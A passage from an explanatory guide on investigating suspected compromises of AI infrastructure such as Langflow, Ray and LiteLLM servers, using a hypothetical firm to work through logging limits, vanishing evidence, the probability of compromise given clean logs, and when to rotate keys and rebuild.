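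Privacy rules can limit these logs. Microsoft notes that privacy-protecting defaults reduce the evidence available to investigators, and recommends resolving this conflict before an incident. Pellworth's prompts contain law firms' contracts, so a complete log would be another store of confidential documents to protect. Pellworth could instead log the time, key, model, token count and tool names for every request, but not the text. It could then detect many cases of key theft, but couldn't tell which clauses an attacker had read.

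An unexpected process is stronger evidence of an attack on some servers than on others. A vLLM server should rarely need to open a command shell, whereas Langflow runs users' code as part of its normal work. The team should measure processor load from outside the affected software. The malware in the second Ray campaign hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard, though the cloud provider's measurements might still have shown it.

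Sometimes the best evidence is in another system. Cyber Security News describes a case from Sysdig in which an attacker copied AWS keys from a Langflow container and used them to explore the victim's cloud account. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet*, the attacker first tested the keys with a request to AWS's identity service. Investigators who examined only the Langflow server could have found the break-in but missed the intruder's move to the cloud account.

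Comparing hashes is useful for software as well as models. Dholakia and Jaffer published checksums for the LiteLLM releases they had verified, so users could check their installed files. For models, CoSAI recommends copying the weights before containment begins. If someone replaces a suspicious model with a clean download first, investigators can't determine what the attacker changed.

Attackers can also delete logs or turn them off, as one did with the audit log on VulnCheck's Langflow decoy. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about tools that use AI agents to automate attacks, recommends sending logs to a separate, protected system and watching for disabled security tools and sudden bursts of activity. These AI tools don't change attackers' methods, so the signs in the table should still apply.

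### Evidence that disappears

Production AI systems often run in containers, which engineers replace rather than repair. Replacing a container deletes its memory and any files written inside it, including the attacker's programs. Logs survive only if the system has already sent them elsewhere. Malware on the host machine or a shared storage volume may also survive, so the attacker may still have access after the team has lost the evidence.

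Rented GPU servers have the same problem. A team may rent one for a training run and return it the next day, and the provider usually then wipes the disk. The provider's billing and network records may remain, but they rarely show which programs ran.

Staging systems often have few logs because storage costs money and teams don't expect to need a record of test traffic. Teams may also turn off alerts there, since they deliberately cause errors during testing that look like attacks.

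Notebook servers are also difficult to check because their purpose is to run new code, so an intruder's commands look much like a researcher's. The saved notebook doesn't include commands that someone ran and then deleted. Some notebook software keeps a separate command history, but usually in a file that anyone with the researcher's permissions can erase.

### How much do clean logs prove?

The earlier formula for flaws missing from a list also works for clean logs, with *p* as the chance of compromise before the search and *d* as the share of intrusions that the logs would reveal. It assumes no false alarms, so an uncompromised machine always produces clean logs:

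P(compromised, given clean logs) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose Pellworth puts the chance that someone has broken into a machine at 10%:

| Share of intrusions the logs would reveal | Calculation | Chance of compromise after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.03 / 0.93 | 3.2% |
| 20% | 0.08 / 0.98 | 8.2% |
| 0% (no logs) | 0.10 / 1.00 | 10% |

A clean search is fairly reassuring if the logs are good, but if they are poor it leaves the estimated chance of compromise almost unchanged. False alarms would make a clean search less reassuring still. If 20% of uncompromised machines also produced suspicious logs, the figures in the first two rows would rise to 4% and 10%. The logs in the second row would then be useless, because compromised and uncompromised machines would look suspicious equally often.

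Missing logs also lower *d*. Suppose a search finds 70% of the intrusions in the period the logs cover, but the logs cover only 90 of the 118 days in the Langflow example. If an intrusion was equally likely on any day, the search would find about 53% of all intrusions, and a clean result would leave a 4.9% chance of compromise.

Logs can also mislead even when they are complete. Forensic Focus' *DFIR News, 28 Sep 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365's main audit log records file downloads as ordinary file access and misses theft through Graph, the interface that programs use to read Microsoft 365 data. An investigator who searched that log for downloads might find none, even if someone had copied every file.

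Few teams know their value of *d*, but they can estimate it by running harmless test attacks and counting how many they find in the logs. Checking a second source helps only if it can reveal intrusions that the first would miss. If two independent sources each revealed 70% of intrusions, clean results from both would reduce a 10% chance of intrusion to about 1%. Two logs stored on the same machine are not independent, because an intruder could erase both.

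### When to replace keys and rebuild without proof

A team often has to act before it knows whether anyone broke in. Let *q* be the remaining chance of compromise, *C* the cost of replacing the keys and rebuilding the machine, and *L* the loss that this would prevent if there were an intruder. Acting costs *C* either way, while doing nothing has an expected cost of *qL*. So the team should act when

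*q* > *C* / *L*

With invented costs for Pellworth's four systems, the rule gives these thresholds:

| System | Cost of new keys and a rebuild | Loss from a missed intruder | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Build system | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 1% |
| Notebook server | $12,000 | $200,000 | 6% |
| Staging copy | $1,000 | $5,000 | 20% |

If a clean search left a 3.2% chance of compromise, Pellworth would rebuild the gateway and the build system. At 8.2%, it would also rebuild the notebook server. It would not rebuild the staging copy in either case, even though that is the cheapest of the four to replace.

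Suppose attackers are exploiting the flaw in the file-unpacking library, and Pellworth thinks there is a 10% chance that its build system has unpacked a malicious file. Pellworth deletes the temporary machines after each job, so the remaining logs would reveal perhaps 20% of intrusions. A search of those logs finds nothing, which lowers the chance only to 8.2%. Rebuilding the system costs $10,000, while doing nothing has an expected cost of about $82,000.

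If Pellworth rebuilt in a hundred similar cases, it would spend about $920,000 on 92 build systems that nobody had attacked. But if it never rebuilt, it would miss eight intruders, at a cost of $8 million. The estimate of the loss is very rough, but rebuilding is cheaper as long as a missed intruder would cost more than about $122,000.

The rule assumes that the team acts in time to prevent the loss. If an intruder had already published a malicious image, rebuilding the build system wouldn't remove it from production. Pellworth should therefore work in this order:

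1. Stop production from fetching new images, and save the build system's disk and memory.
2. Revoke the publishing credential and every other secret on the machine.
3. Rebuild from a trusted outside source, not from an image that the suspect system made.
4. Issue new credentials only to the rebuilt machine, since an intruder on the old one could steal them again.
5. Check the images published since the attack could have begun, and replace any that Pellworth can't verify.

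For step 2, Corgea (2026) lists secrets that attackers could reach on build systems affected by the LiteLLM theft, including cloud credentials, GitHub and GitLab tokens, package-publishing credentials, Kubernetes tokens, SSH keys and AI providers' keys.

Replacing keys is often worthwhile even when a rebuild isn't, because it usually takes much less work. The Hacker News advises anyone with a publicly exposed Langflow server to change its keys and database passwords as a precaution. If a malicious package has run on a machine, the team can skip the estimate and replace the keys immediately.

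Preparation lowers the threshold for acting. If Pellworth automated rebuilding its notebook server and cut the cost from $12,000 to $2,000, the threshold would fall from 6% to 1%, and a rebuild would make sense even after a search of good logs found nothing. In its alert, CISA recommends practicing how to collect disk images and memory captures, and naming in advance the people who may carry out approved containment actions. Otherwise the engineer on duty may spend the first hours looking for someone authorized to turn off the gateway.
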